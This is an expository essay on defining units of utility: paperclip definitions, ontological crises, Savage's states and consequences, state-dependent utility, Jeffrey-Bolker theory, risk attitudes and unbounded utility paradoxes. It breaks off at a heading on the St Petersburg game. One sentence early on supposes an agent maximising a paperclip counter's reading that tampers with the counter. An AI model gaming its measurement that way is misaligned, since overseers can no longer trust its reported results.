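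To work out that number, the machine needs a definition of a paperclip. The definition must settle whether a bent wire counts if it has never held any paper, and whether a clip counts if it is plastic or too small to see. These details hardly matter to an office manager, but two maximisers with the same formula and slightly different definitions would fill the universe with different things. If the definition sets no minimum size, for example, the machine will make the smallest objects that qualify, because a tonne of steel yields far more specks than office-sized clips.

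Arbital's definition also needs to specify which clock measures the seconds. Under the theory of relativity, a paperclip on a fast spaceship can last fewer seconds by the ship's clock than by a clock on Earth.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

We could try to define a paperclip in terms of physics, perhaps as a certain number of iron atoms in a certain shape, but that works only while the agent's physics contains atoms. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its utility function may assign numbers to the states of that model. If the agent then adopts a better model, the old function may not apply to anything in it. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

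An agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a model based on quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. Before the agent can plan, it needs a way to express its goal in the new model.

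One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those changes. A machine built to maximize the reading on a paperclip counter might tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips.

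He tries translation instead, using a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and assigns a utility of 1 to being in the right-hand end cell and 0 to being in any other. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program searches for a mapping from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and for a second mapping in the opposite direction. The aim is for the agent to be able to translate its situation from either model into the other, predict there what an action will do and what the agent will see, and translate the prediction back with as little error as possible. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to.

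The best of ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. It matched the new middle cell with the second and third old cells, with probability of about one half each. So the right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

The method looks less natural with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same mapping would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. That 0.5 comes from a resemblance between two models, and no gamble the agent has accepted supports it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states and needs too much computation for large ones.

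An ontological crisis can also leave an agent unable to identify the anchor outcomes. Suppose we define one unit as the difference in utility between the current world and the same world with one more paperclip. That unit is defined only as long as the agent can identify both worlds in its current model.

### States, consequences and a sick wife

Even an agent whose picture of the world never changes has to decide how much detail to include when describing an outcome. The American statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he extended expected utility to choices where the probabilities aren't given. He distinguished states, which are the ways the world might be that the agent can't control, from consequences, which are what the agent ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For example, strolling without an umbrella leads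 to a "miserable wet stroll" if it rains and a "very comfortable stroll" if it doesn't.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, we can derive a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. One of the axioms requires the agent to rank any two consequences in the same order whichever state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that "I drink lemonade this weekend" can break this rule, but adding "in hot weather" to the description prevents that.

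Savage knew that nobody could consider everything that might ever come of a decision, even when planning a picnic, so people make decisions within what he called small worlds, which leave out most distinctions. His example was a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. On a simple analysis, the man is choosing among three sure things. But how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on the weather, the repair bills and much else, so "the convertible" is an act in a larger world, and its utility is an average over what might happen to its owner.

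Savage gave no general rule for choosing a small world. He also showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from the larger world it simplifies.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she may not survive. We want to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive by offering him bets on it, but money may not be worth the same to him if she dies.

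In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In each case, winning $x has a utility of x for him if she lives.

| If his wife dies, Mr Smith … | Utility of $x if she dies | His real probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| cares about nothing | the same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
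| becomes more cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent answer |
| gives up worldly goods | −x | 1/3 | less likely than the impossible |

In the first row, a bet that pays $1 if she lives is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to him, and a bet that pays $1 if she dies is worth ½ × ½ = ¼. So he bets like someone who thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

In the third row, the husband's apparent probabilities depend on the size of the prize. He can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 5 and the other bet 10, so he seems to think her death is less likely than the other event. For a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other 0.9, so he seems to think her death is more likely. The husband in the last row would choose a bet he can't win over one that pays him if his wife dies.

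An observer could notice that something was wrong with the last two husbands, because they violate Savage's axioms, but the first two satisfy every axiom, so an observer could not tell from their choices that the probabilities were false.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences too briefly. "$50" should be "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and Mr Smith can value these differently. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including impossible ones, such as Mr Smith getting "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in the state where the operation fails. Describing consequences in more detail creates more of these impossible assignments.

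Savage was willing to accept this. He admitted it might seem grotesque to say he wouldn't mind being hanged so long as it didn't damage his health or reputation, but he thought his framework needed such language. Others have been less comfortable with it. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) propose working with "contingencies", which need not settle every uncertainty, so that researchers could at least in principle observe people choosing among the acts.

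### Dollars or yen?

A concrete prize can distort the beliefs we infer from an agent's bets, even when nobody is ill. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this in 1990 with an example about exchange rates, simplified here to two states. A dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. Suppose an agent is risk-neutral over sums this small and is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 in state 1 and one that pays $1 in state 2.

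An observer in New York assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both states. If p is the agent's probability for state 1, the indifference gives

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 1, so p = 1/2.

An observer in Tokyo assumes that a yen is worth the same in both states. In yen, the first bet pays 100 in state 1 and the second pays 200 in state 2. The same indifference now gives

p × 100 = (1 − p) × 200, so p = 2/3.

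Further bets won't settle the matter. A guaranteed 200 yen is $2 in state 1 and $1 in state 2. By the New York figures it is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = $1.50, so the agent should find it as good as a guaranteed $1.50. In Tokyo, a guaranteed $1.50 is 150 yen in state 1 and 300 yen in state 2, which is worth ⅔ × 150 + ⅓ × 300 = 200 yen. The two observers predict the same choice, and will do so for every other bet in either currency. We can learn only the product of a state's probability and the utility of the prize in that state from bets. If we double one factor, halve the other, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice stays the same.

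Choosing a dollar as the unit is therefore more than a convention when we don't already know the agent's probabilities, because it assumes that an extra dollar adds the same utility in every state. We could avoid the assumption by choosing "an extra dollar in state 1" as the unit. But then we would need to find the utility of an extra dollar in state 2, and we can't infer that from the bets.

The problem goes away when the probabilities are known. If everyone knows that a fair coin decides the exchange rate, the agent's indifference shows that a dollar adds the same utility in both states and that a yen adds twice as much in state 1 as in state 2.

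The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler use a similar idea to recover beliefs, and Baccelli applies it to Mr Smith. We ask him to rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities over full outcomes, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Suppose such a lottery gives the operation's two results equal chances, and he says that an extra $2 if his wife dies would be as good as an extra $1 if she lives. Money is then worth half as much to him if she dies. If he also treats $2 on her death as equal to $1 on her survival in real bets, he must think the two results equally likely.

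The drawback is that Mr Smith can't choose how likely his wife is to survive, so many of the comparisons we ask him to make are between options he could never actually choose between. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. This is a problem for economists who want to define utility by choices alone, but less of one for anyone willing to rely on what Mr Smith says he would prefer.

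### Does a coin toss belong in the outcome?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which the description of the outcome leaves out how it comes about. Two people would benefit equally from something that only one of them can have, and it seems fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them. *VNM expected utility theory* has a similar case in which a parent can give a car to a son or a daughter. The parent is indifferent between the two outcomes, but prefers tossing a coin to choosing either one.

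The Independence axiom rules out preferring the coin toss to simply giving the car to one of the children. Let S mean that the son gets the car and D that the daughter does. Since S ~ D, we can replace S with D inside the toss, so ½S + ½D is as good as ½D + ½D, which is D. If S and D both have a utility of 1, the toss must also have an expected utility of 1.

A natural reply is that the toss belongs in the outcome. "The son gets the car after a fair toss" (S′) and "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" (D′) are different outcomes from S and D, and a parent who cares about fairness may prefer them. Suppose no car for anyone has a utility of 0, S and D each have 1, and S′ and D′ each have 1.1. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, and fairness is worth a tenth as much to the parent as giving one child the car. To hold a toss instead of simply choosing a child, this parent would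 accept a risk of up to 1/11 that nobody gets a car, since 10/11 × 1.1 = 1.

This reply also explains why the parent doesn't keep tossing. Suppose the daughter wins, and the son points out that the parent still prefers a toss to simply giving her the car, an argument like one the economist Mark Machina discussed in 1989. On the finer description, the parent now faces D′, which is already as good as another toss.

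The reply has a drawback, which the essay acknowledges. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from, and it requires preferences over lotteries with any probabilities. One such lottery gives S′ with probability 0.9 and D′ with probability 0.1. The parent would have to consider a 90% chance that the son wins a fair toss, which is as impossible as Mr Smith's wife surviving an operation that kills her.

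The essay also offers a way to keep the original, simple description of the outcomes. We can take the parent's indifference to mean that the parent has no preference strong enough to justify a real sacrifice in the context. The parent may then favour a toss when it requires no sacrifice, but not a procedure with a 2% chance that neither child gets a car. However, this approach assigns no number to the parent's small preference for fairness.

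A more general worry is that if we can always add detail to outcomes until the axioms hold, the axioms seem to rule nothing out. The circle in the diner's preferences among beer, steak and ice cream would disappear if we treated "steak when I could have had beer" and "steak when I could have had ice cream" as different outcomes. We could likewise reconcile the choices in Allais's example with the axioms by separating "$0" from "$0 after turning down a sure $2,400".

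In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care whether a child received a fair chance, so S and S′ are different outcomes. It is hard to see why someone eating a steak should care that the alternative was beer, so the diner's preferences remain circular.

Allais's case is harder. Someone who gives up a sure $2,400 and wins nothing may feel regret, which seems reasonable to avoid. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some theorists explain people's choices in this case by the risk itself, not by how anyone feels afterwards.

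Broome's rule stops the axioms from becoming empty, but applying it requires a view about which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms can't supply one. Someone who thinks that any preference is as reasonable as any other can't use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another response: accept that the axioms exclude very little, and treat them as a framework for measuring what an agent believes and wants. That may be enough for someone who only wants to construct a scale, but it doesn't determine how many different outcomes "one more dollar" covers, and each of them could add a different amount of utility.

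### Utilities without complete outcomes

An outcome may not need a complete description to carry a utility. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory that doesn't require complete descriptions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces it with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, "a refreshing swim with friends". A swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are.

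Jeffrey assigns utilities to propositions (also called events), such as "I have a swim". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Suppose a swim without cramp has utility 10, a swim with cramp has utility −20, and one swim in ten leads to cramp. The swim then has utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is also an average, perhaps of a 2% chance of drowning, with utility −1,000, and a 98% chance of getting ashore, with utility 0. Under Bolker's axioms, every proposition can be divided further in this way, so the process never reaches a final outcome.

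Propositions also keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them, so the agent doesn't have to rank a 90% chance that the son wins a fair toss, or sunshine tomorrow on condition that a coin lands heads. A weaker axiom called Averaging replaces Independence. It requires that if A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them.

Jeffrey's theory has a well-known problem as a guide to action. Broome describes two selfish twins who think alike, each deciding whether to be nice or nasty to the other. Each twin does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. But one twin's being nice is good evidence that the other will be nice too, so Jeffrey's formula can give being nice the higher utility, even though it doesn't influence the other twin's choice. Broome thinks this counts against the theory as an account of decisions, but not as an account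 of how good it would be for something to be true.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the theory to argue against what he calls reductive utility, the view that utility is a function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, this function must detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski prefers to start from things the agent can think about. He treats tables and chairs the same as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. An agent could then assign a utility to "there are more paperclips" without a formula for finding paperclips in a list of particles.

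His other argument concerns a button. An agent gets 10 utils for pressing it on any day, and −10 if it never does. To compute the utility of an infinite history, a program would check each day for a press. If there isn't one, the program searches forever and never returns −10. But the agent needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can lower each day that it doesn't.

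A review published below Demski's essay agrees that a change of ontology is a real problem for utilities defined on physical worlds, but argues that Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the agent's propositions and how their utilities change as the agent learns. Without those details, an agent that replaces its model of physics still doesn't know what "there are more paperclips" means in the new one.

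The reviewer also doubts that the button example generalises. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can easily work out whether the agent presses the button on any given day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the agent ever presses it. Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that defining utilities on events doesn't depend on the point about computability. The reviewer's objection about language seems more serious, because it applies to paperclips as much as to quarks.

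Concrete anchors also become less stable in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the zero is "I stay at home" and the unit is the gain from staying at home to having a swim. On the scale above, with home at 0, that unit is 7. If the swimmer then learns that the water is unusually cold and the chance of cramp is 30%, the swim's utility falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. The unit has shrunk to a seventh, though the swimmer still feels the same about cramp and about swimming without it.

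Two anchors may not even be enough to fix the scale. As Broome explains, if U represents an agent's preferences in Jeffrey's theory, so may

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d),

for certain numbers a, b, c and d, provided that we also change the probabilities to match. With c = 0 this is the familiar change of zero and unit. With other values of c, it can alter the ratios between differences in utility. Here are two descriptions of a farmer's attitude to the coming harvest, the second of which comes from the first by setting a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1.

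| Proposition | Probability (first) | Utility (first) | Probability (second) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harvest | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Average harvest | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Good harvest | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Poor or average | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Average or good | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |

Both descriptions put the five propositions in the same order. If we take a poor harvest as 0 and a good one as 1, an average harvest has a utility of 1/2 on the first description and 3/4 on the second. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a standard gamble would decide between the two descriptions. But Jeffrey's farmer ranks only propositions with the probabilities they already have, and doesn't consider artificial lotteries between a good harvest and a poor one.

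The scale becomes as definite as von Neumann and Morgenstern's if the farmer's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then c has to be 0. It also becomes that definite if we can establish the farmer's probabilities independently. The philosopher James Joyce, for example, adds axioms about which events the agent considers more likely than others. Once we know that the farmer gives a poor harvest a probability of 1/4 and not 1/8, only the first description fits, and two anchors are again enough to fix the scale.

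## When is utility simply the amount of some good?

We can find the utility of any outcome by fixing two anchors and asking enough questions about gambles. The other proposal holds that utility is simply the amount of some good, so we would only need to count that good. This proposal is most promising for an agent that cares only about paperclips and always wants more of them.

Even here, always wanting more determines only how someone ranks amounts. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are collectors who care only about how many paperclips they own. Ann's utility for n paperclips is n, Bob's is √n and Carol's is n/(n + 1,000). All three functions rise with n, so all three collectors prefer 1,501 paperclips to 1,500, and they make the same choices between any certain amounts. Now suppose each is offered either 1,500 paperclips for certain or a coin flip between 4,000 and none.

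| | Utility of n paperclips | Utility of 1,500 for certain | Expected utility of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | n | 1,500 | 2,000 | the flip |
| Bob | √n | 38.7 | 31.6 | 1,500 |
| Carol | n/(n + 1,000) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,500 |

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the lottery. For this flip, it is 2,000 paperclips for Ann, 1,000 for Bob and about 667 for Carol. If we scored the options by counting paperclips, we would predict Ann's choice correctly but get Bob's and Carol's wrong.

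### Risk neutrality

Ann is risk-neutral in paperclips, meaning she is indifferent between any lottery over amounts of them and getting the lottery's average amount for certain. If an agent always prefers more of a good, her utility has the form U(n) = an + b, where n is the amount of the good and a is positive, exactly when she is risk-neutral in the good and nothing else that matters to her varies.

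One direction of the proof is short. If U(n) = an + b, the expected utility of a lottery is a times the average amount, plus b, which is also the utility of getting that average amount for certain.

For the other direction, let no paperclips have utility 0 and one paperclip have utility 1. A lottery with a 1/n chance of n paperclips, and otherwise none, gives one paperclip on average. A risk-neutral agent finds it exactly as good as one paperclip for certain, so

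1 = (1/n) × U(n), and therefore U(n) = n.

Any other utility function for this agent has the form an + b, because only the zero and the unit can change. So the two proposals agree for a risk-neutral agent. If we assign 0 to "no paperclips" and 1 to "one paperclip", the utility scale we build from gambles equals the number of paperclips.

The count has a natural zero, but Ann's utility still doesn't, since 5n − 300 would represent her choices equally well.

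Utility can also differ from the amount of a good when something else varies. Suppose an office worker values each paperclip at 1 util when there is paper to clip and at 0.1 when there isn't. The worker is risk-neutral in paperclips in both situations, but prefers 200 paperclips with paper to 1,000 without.

*Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* (Harvey 1987) establishes risk neutrality using only coin flips that add or subtract the same amount. If an agent is always indifferent between x for certain and a flip between x + h and x − h, the utility of x is halfway between the utilities of x + h and x − h. Repeatedly halving the gaps gives points on a straight line, as close together as we like. Because the agent always prefers more, the utilities between those points must also lie on the line. Without that preference, some very irregular, nonlinear functions would also pass the test.

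A person can also be risk-neutral in a measure other than the plain count. Harvey considers someone who is indifferent between an amount for certain and a coin flip that doubles or halves it. This person's utility is the logarithm of the amount, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds as much utility as going from 2,000 to 4,000. We could still call this utility an amount, namely the number of doublings. Bob's utility is likewise an amount, the side of the square he could make by laying out his paperclips in equal rows. Any utility function is linear in some measure, if only in utility itself. The claim that utility is the amount of a good is therefore informative only if we say beforehand how to measure the good.

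### Risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in a good if it never prefers a lottery over amounts of that good to getting the lottery's average amount for certain. Wakker (1989), in *Nonincreasing risk aversion*, gives the standard result that an agent with a continuous utility function is risk-averse exactly when that function is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph.

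Bob's coin flip between no paperclips and 4,000 shows why. It gives him 2,000 paperclips on average, and the height of his utility curve at 2,000 is 44.7. The flip's expected utility is only 31.6, the height at 2,000 of the straight line joining the curve's points at 0 and 4,000. The more the curve bends, the further the certainty equivalent falls below the average. If the curve bends the other way, the agent prefers the lottery to getting its average for certain.

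A curved utility function is nearly straight over a short stretch. If Bob has a million paperclips and faces a coin flip to win or lose 100, he would give up only about a four-hundredth of a paperclip to avoid the risk. When the stakes are small compared with what he has, we can score his options by counting paperclips and make almost no mistakes. Counting becomes less reliable when the stakes are large.

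### Adding the same amount to every prize

Pfanzagl (1959), in *A general theory of measurement applications to utility*, considered a requirement weaker than risk neutrality. Adding a fixed amount to every prize in a lottery should raise the lottery's certainty equivalent by that amount. This has some appeal, because if a collector will have 1,000 paperclips whatever happens, it seems odd for them to affect how many paperclips a coin flip is worth.

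Suppose a fourth collector, Dan, has the utility function 1 − e^(−n/1,000). The table shows what happens when we add 1,000 paperclips to both prizes.

| | Certainty equivalent, 0 or 4,000 | Certainty equivalent, 1,000 or 5,000 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob | 1,000 | 2,618 | 1,618 |
| Carol | 667 | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Dan | 675 | 1,675 | 1,000 |

Ann and Dan satisfy the condition. Only linear and exponential utility functions do, and we can derive this from the uniqueness of utility functions. Choose the zero so that U(0) = 0. If adding m to every prize raises every certainty equivalent by m, the lotteries stay in the same order. So U(x + m), treated as a function of x, represents the same preferences as U(x), and there must be numbers a(m) > 0 and b(m) such that

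U(x + m) = a(m)U(x) + b(m).

Setting x = 0 gives b(m) = U(m). Since x + m is the same as m + x, we can also exchange the two letters:

a(m)U(x) + U(m) = a(x)U(m) + U(x).

It follows that (a(x) − 1)/U(x) is the same number, k, for every x except 0. If k is 0, then a(x) is always 1 and U(x + m) = U(x) + U(m). Equal additions to x then add equal utility, so U is linear. If k isn't 0, then U(x) = (a(x) − 1)/k, and substituting this into the first equation gives a(x + m) = a(x)a(m). A steadily rising or falling function with that property must be an exponential, e^(rx).

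Harvey proves the same result from fewer lotteries. The proof uses only bets in which the agent stakes some amount to gain the same amount, and it requires that the lowest chance of winning the agent will accept never depends on what the agent already has. To stake 1,000 paperclips, Ann needs a 50% chance of winning and Dan needs 73%, however many they own. Bob needs 71% if he has 1,000 paperclips but only 57% if he has 2,000.

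An agent who passes this test may therefore still be very averse to risk. A second test, which Ann passes but Dan fails, is whether multiplying every prize by the same number also multiplies the certainty equivalent by that number. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) cites a proof that this happens only if utility is a logarithm or a power of the amount, such as √n or n itself. When we double the prizes to 0 and 8,000, Bob's certainty equivalent doubles to 2,000, but Dan's rises only from 675 to 693. Only linear utility passes both tests.

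Dan's utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, so he would rather have 694 paperclips for certain than an even chance of any prize, however large. By Pfanzagl's condition, this would still be true if he already had a million paperclips.

### When there is no largest amount

Dan's and Carol's utilities are bounded above, meaning that some number exceeds every value they take, while Ann's and Bob's are unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the difference with a series of trades in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They use years of life, but paperclips work as well. A collector starts with one paperclip for certain. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999.

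Ann accepts every trade because each makes her expected utility almost ten times larger. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. Being risk-averse doesn't protect Bob, who also accepts every trade because each roughly triples his expected utility. Carol accepts six trades, which give her a 99.4% chance of a million paperclips. She then refuses any trade that would lower that chance to 99.3%, however many paperclips it offers.

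Beckstead and Thomas call preferences like Ann's and Bob's reckless and preferences like Carol's timid. They prove that every way of valuing such gambles is reckless, is timid or violates Transitivity. For agents who maximise expected utility, being reckless amounts to having unbounded utility, and being timid amounts to having bounded utility.

Ann's choices may be unwise, but they are consistent so far. Each gamble has only two possible outcomes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries with finitely many. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem doesn't prove that agents should maximise expected utility when there are infinitely many outcomes, and proposes adding the hypothesis that they should. This is a natural extension, but it leads to a contradiction in Ann's case.

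Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that no preferences over all lotteries, including infinite ones, can have these three properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers both A to B and B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. "More than twice as good" means that the agent would give up the earlier outcome for an even chance of the later one and a fixed starting outcome.
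- Dominance: if we replace every lottery in a mixture with a better one and keep the probabilities the same, the mixture gets better.

The proof doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, or even complete and transitive preferences. For example, we can give Ann a lottery with the prizes and probabilities in the first two columns below, with the pattern continuing forever. We then replace each prize with the coin flip in the third column.

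| Paperclips | Probability | Replace with a coin flip between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 and 27 |
| … | … | … |

Ann prefers every replacement to the prize it replaces. For example, a flip between 0 and 9 paperclips is worth 4.5 paperclips to her, which is more than 3. By Dominance, the new lottery is therefore better than the old one. But the new lottery's chance of one paperclip is half of 1/2, or 1/4, its chance of three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the list. The remaining 1/2 is the chance of none. These are the same prizes and chances as in the old lottery, so Ann prefers the lottery to itself, which is a contradiction.

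If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries is better than an outcome if every lottery in it is better, and worse if every lottery in it is worse. Suppose Ann has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 paperclip, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair is bad on average (the first contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4), so the lottery is worse than no change. If we leave the first gain on its own and pair each loss with the gain after it, the first gain is good and every pair is good on average (the first pair contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8), so the lottery is better than no change.

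### Restricting lotteries, dropping a premise or bounding utility

Several readers of Christiano's essay objected to the infinite lotteries. Ann could keep her linear utility if she considered only lotteries with finitely many prizes, or ones in which huge prizes are so improbable that the expected utility stays finite. For example, her lottery of tripling prizes would have finite expected utility if the probabilities fell by a factor of four at each step instead of two.

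Christiano replies that someone who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should give some probability to facing a game with infinite expected utility. Even a tiny probability makes the expected utility of every option infinite. He also doubts that limiting each decision to finitely many outcomes makes sense if the agent may face infinitely many decisions. For example, his parents' choices about how to raise him affected what he would do in every decision he might face, so those choices seem to have had infinitely many possible outcomes.

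*Utility need not be bounded* tries to restrict the gambles in a principled way. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, and the essay modifies them to allow unbounded utility. The new axioms admit some games of infinite utility as "second-class citizens" and exclude games like the one with alternating gains and losses. The essay compares the excluded games to functions that have no integral, which mathematicians accept.

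Another option is to give up Dominance for infinite mixtures. Ann could treat all infinitely valuable lotteries as equally good, or as impossible to compare. But then she wouldn't care about an extra paperclip added to every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a rule from the philosopher Mark Colyvan that avoids this problem. We take the difference in utility between two options in each possible case, weight it by the case's probability, and add up the results. An extra paperclip in every case then counts as an improvement. But the rule doesn't settle Christiano's example. When we compare the lottery before and after the coin flips, the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so the total depends on the order in which we add them.

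Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that an agent who gives up Dominance in infinite cases can lose money for nothing. Their character Lin values money as Ann values paperclips. She has a ticket for the St Petersburg game, whose prize doubles with each coin toss until one lands heads. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game of the same kind, plus $100. Lin pays $50 to travel to the stranger's house, where she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She keeps her own ticket and goes home $50 poorer. Every possible prize is finite, so she would have refused the swap whatever the other ticket had won, and she could have known this before she left.

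Decision theorists often defend the finite version of Dominance by pointing to losses of this kind. Russell and Isaacs see no reason why the argument should fail when a question has infinitely many possible answers. Giving up Continuity instead doesn't allow Ann to keep her scale either. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that if an agent satisfies Independence for infinite mixtures but not Continuity, its utilities are ordered lists of numbers, and the numbers are bounded.

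Christiano thinks that giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest solution. But he adds that unbounded utility is a claim about what someone prefers, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject it. He suggests that anyone who insists on keeping it give up preferences over lotteries altogether, and perhaps also stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. We would then have no unit of utility, concrete or otherwise, because we need lotteries to measure utilities.

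### "My utility is lives saved, up to ten billion"

Someone who wants both a count and a bound might make this claim. It has at least three meanings.

If there are only ten billion people to save, utility can be linear in lives saved and still have a maximum. The limit then comes from the size of the population rather than the person's preferences. A reader of Christiano's essay similarly suggested that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes. This reading of the limit is the least troubling, but it requires the person to be certain of the limit. If they give any probability to a larger population, they need to say how much they would value saving it.

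The claim may instead mean that utility equals the number of people saved, up to a cap of ten billion. Saving seven billion people then has a utility of seven billion, and saving twenty billion has a utility of ten billion. The person is risk-neutral in lives below the cap, but they no longer always prefer to save more people. Once ten billion are saved, they would make no effort to save another ten billion.

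One of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments shows how the cap affects gambles. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 people. We can repeatedly modify the machine. After the first change, it saves 10,000 people in 99% of wins and 999 in the other 1%. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. Every change seems a clear improvement. After seven changes, the machine saves ten billion people in 99% of wins and 993 in the rest. Someone with the cap must refuse the eighth change, which would save another 90 billion people in 99% of wins, because it would save one fewer person in the other 1%.

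Lives saved elsewhere can also affect our choices, if they count towards the cap of ten billion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant civilisation, which we can't influence, will save ten billion people. We can either save a trillion more people if the civilisation succeeds, or have a one in a trillion chance of saving one person if it fails. Someone with the cap must choose the chance of saving one person, because further lives add no utility once the civilisation has succeeded. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to believe that events in remote galaxies should affect our choices so drastically. The person could count only the lives they save themselves, but then their own past rescues would still count towards the cap.

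The third meaning keeps the preference for saving more people but lets utility level off below ten billion. One such function, with n and the result both in billions, is

U(n) = 10n/(n + 10).

When few lives are at stake, utility is almost the same as the number of lives saved. Saving a million people has a utility of 999,900. But saving one billion has a utility of about 0.91 billion, saving ten billion has a utility of 5 billion, and saving a hundred billion has a utility of about 9.1 billion. At these larger numbers, utility is no longer the number of lives saved. The person is risk-averse in lives at every scale, and they accept the first nineteen changes to the raffle machine but refuse the twentieth.

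On this scale, no outcome has twice the utility of saving ten billion people, because that would be a utility of 10 billion, which no number of lives reaches. This person would therefore rather save ten billion people for certain than take an even chance of saving any number. With the cap, the problem starts just above five billion lives. Saving six billion people has a utility of 6 billion, and no outcome has a utility of 12 billion, not even saving twelve billion people.

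## Can dollars be the unit?

Money looks like a more promising unit than paperclips, because almost everyone wants it and many things already have a price. The mathematicians who first studied games of chance valued gambles in money. Most of them, including Huygens, took the fair price of a gamble to be its average payoff, until this rule gave an absurd answer for a simple game.

### The St Petersburg game

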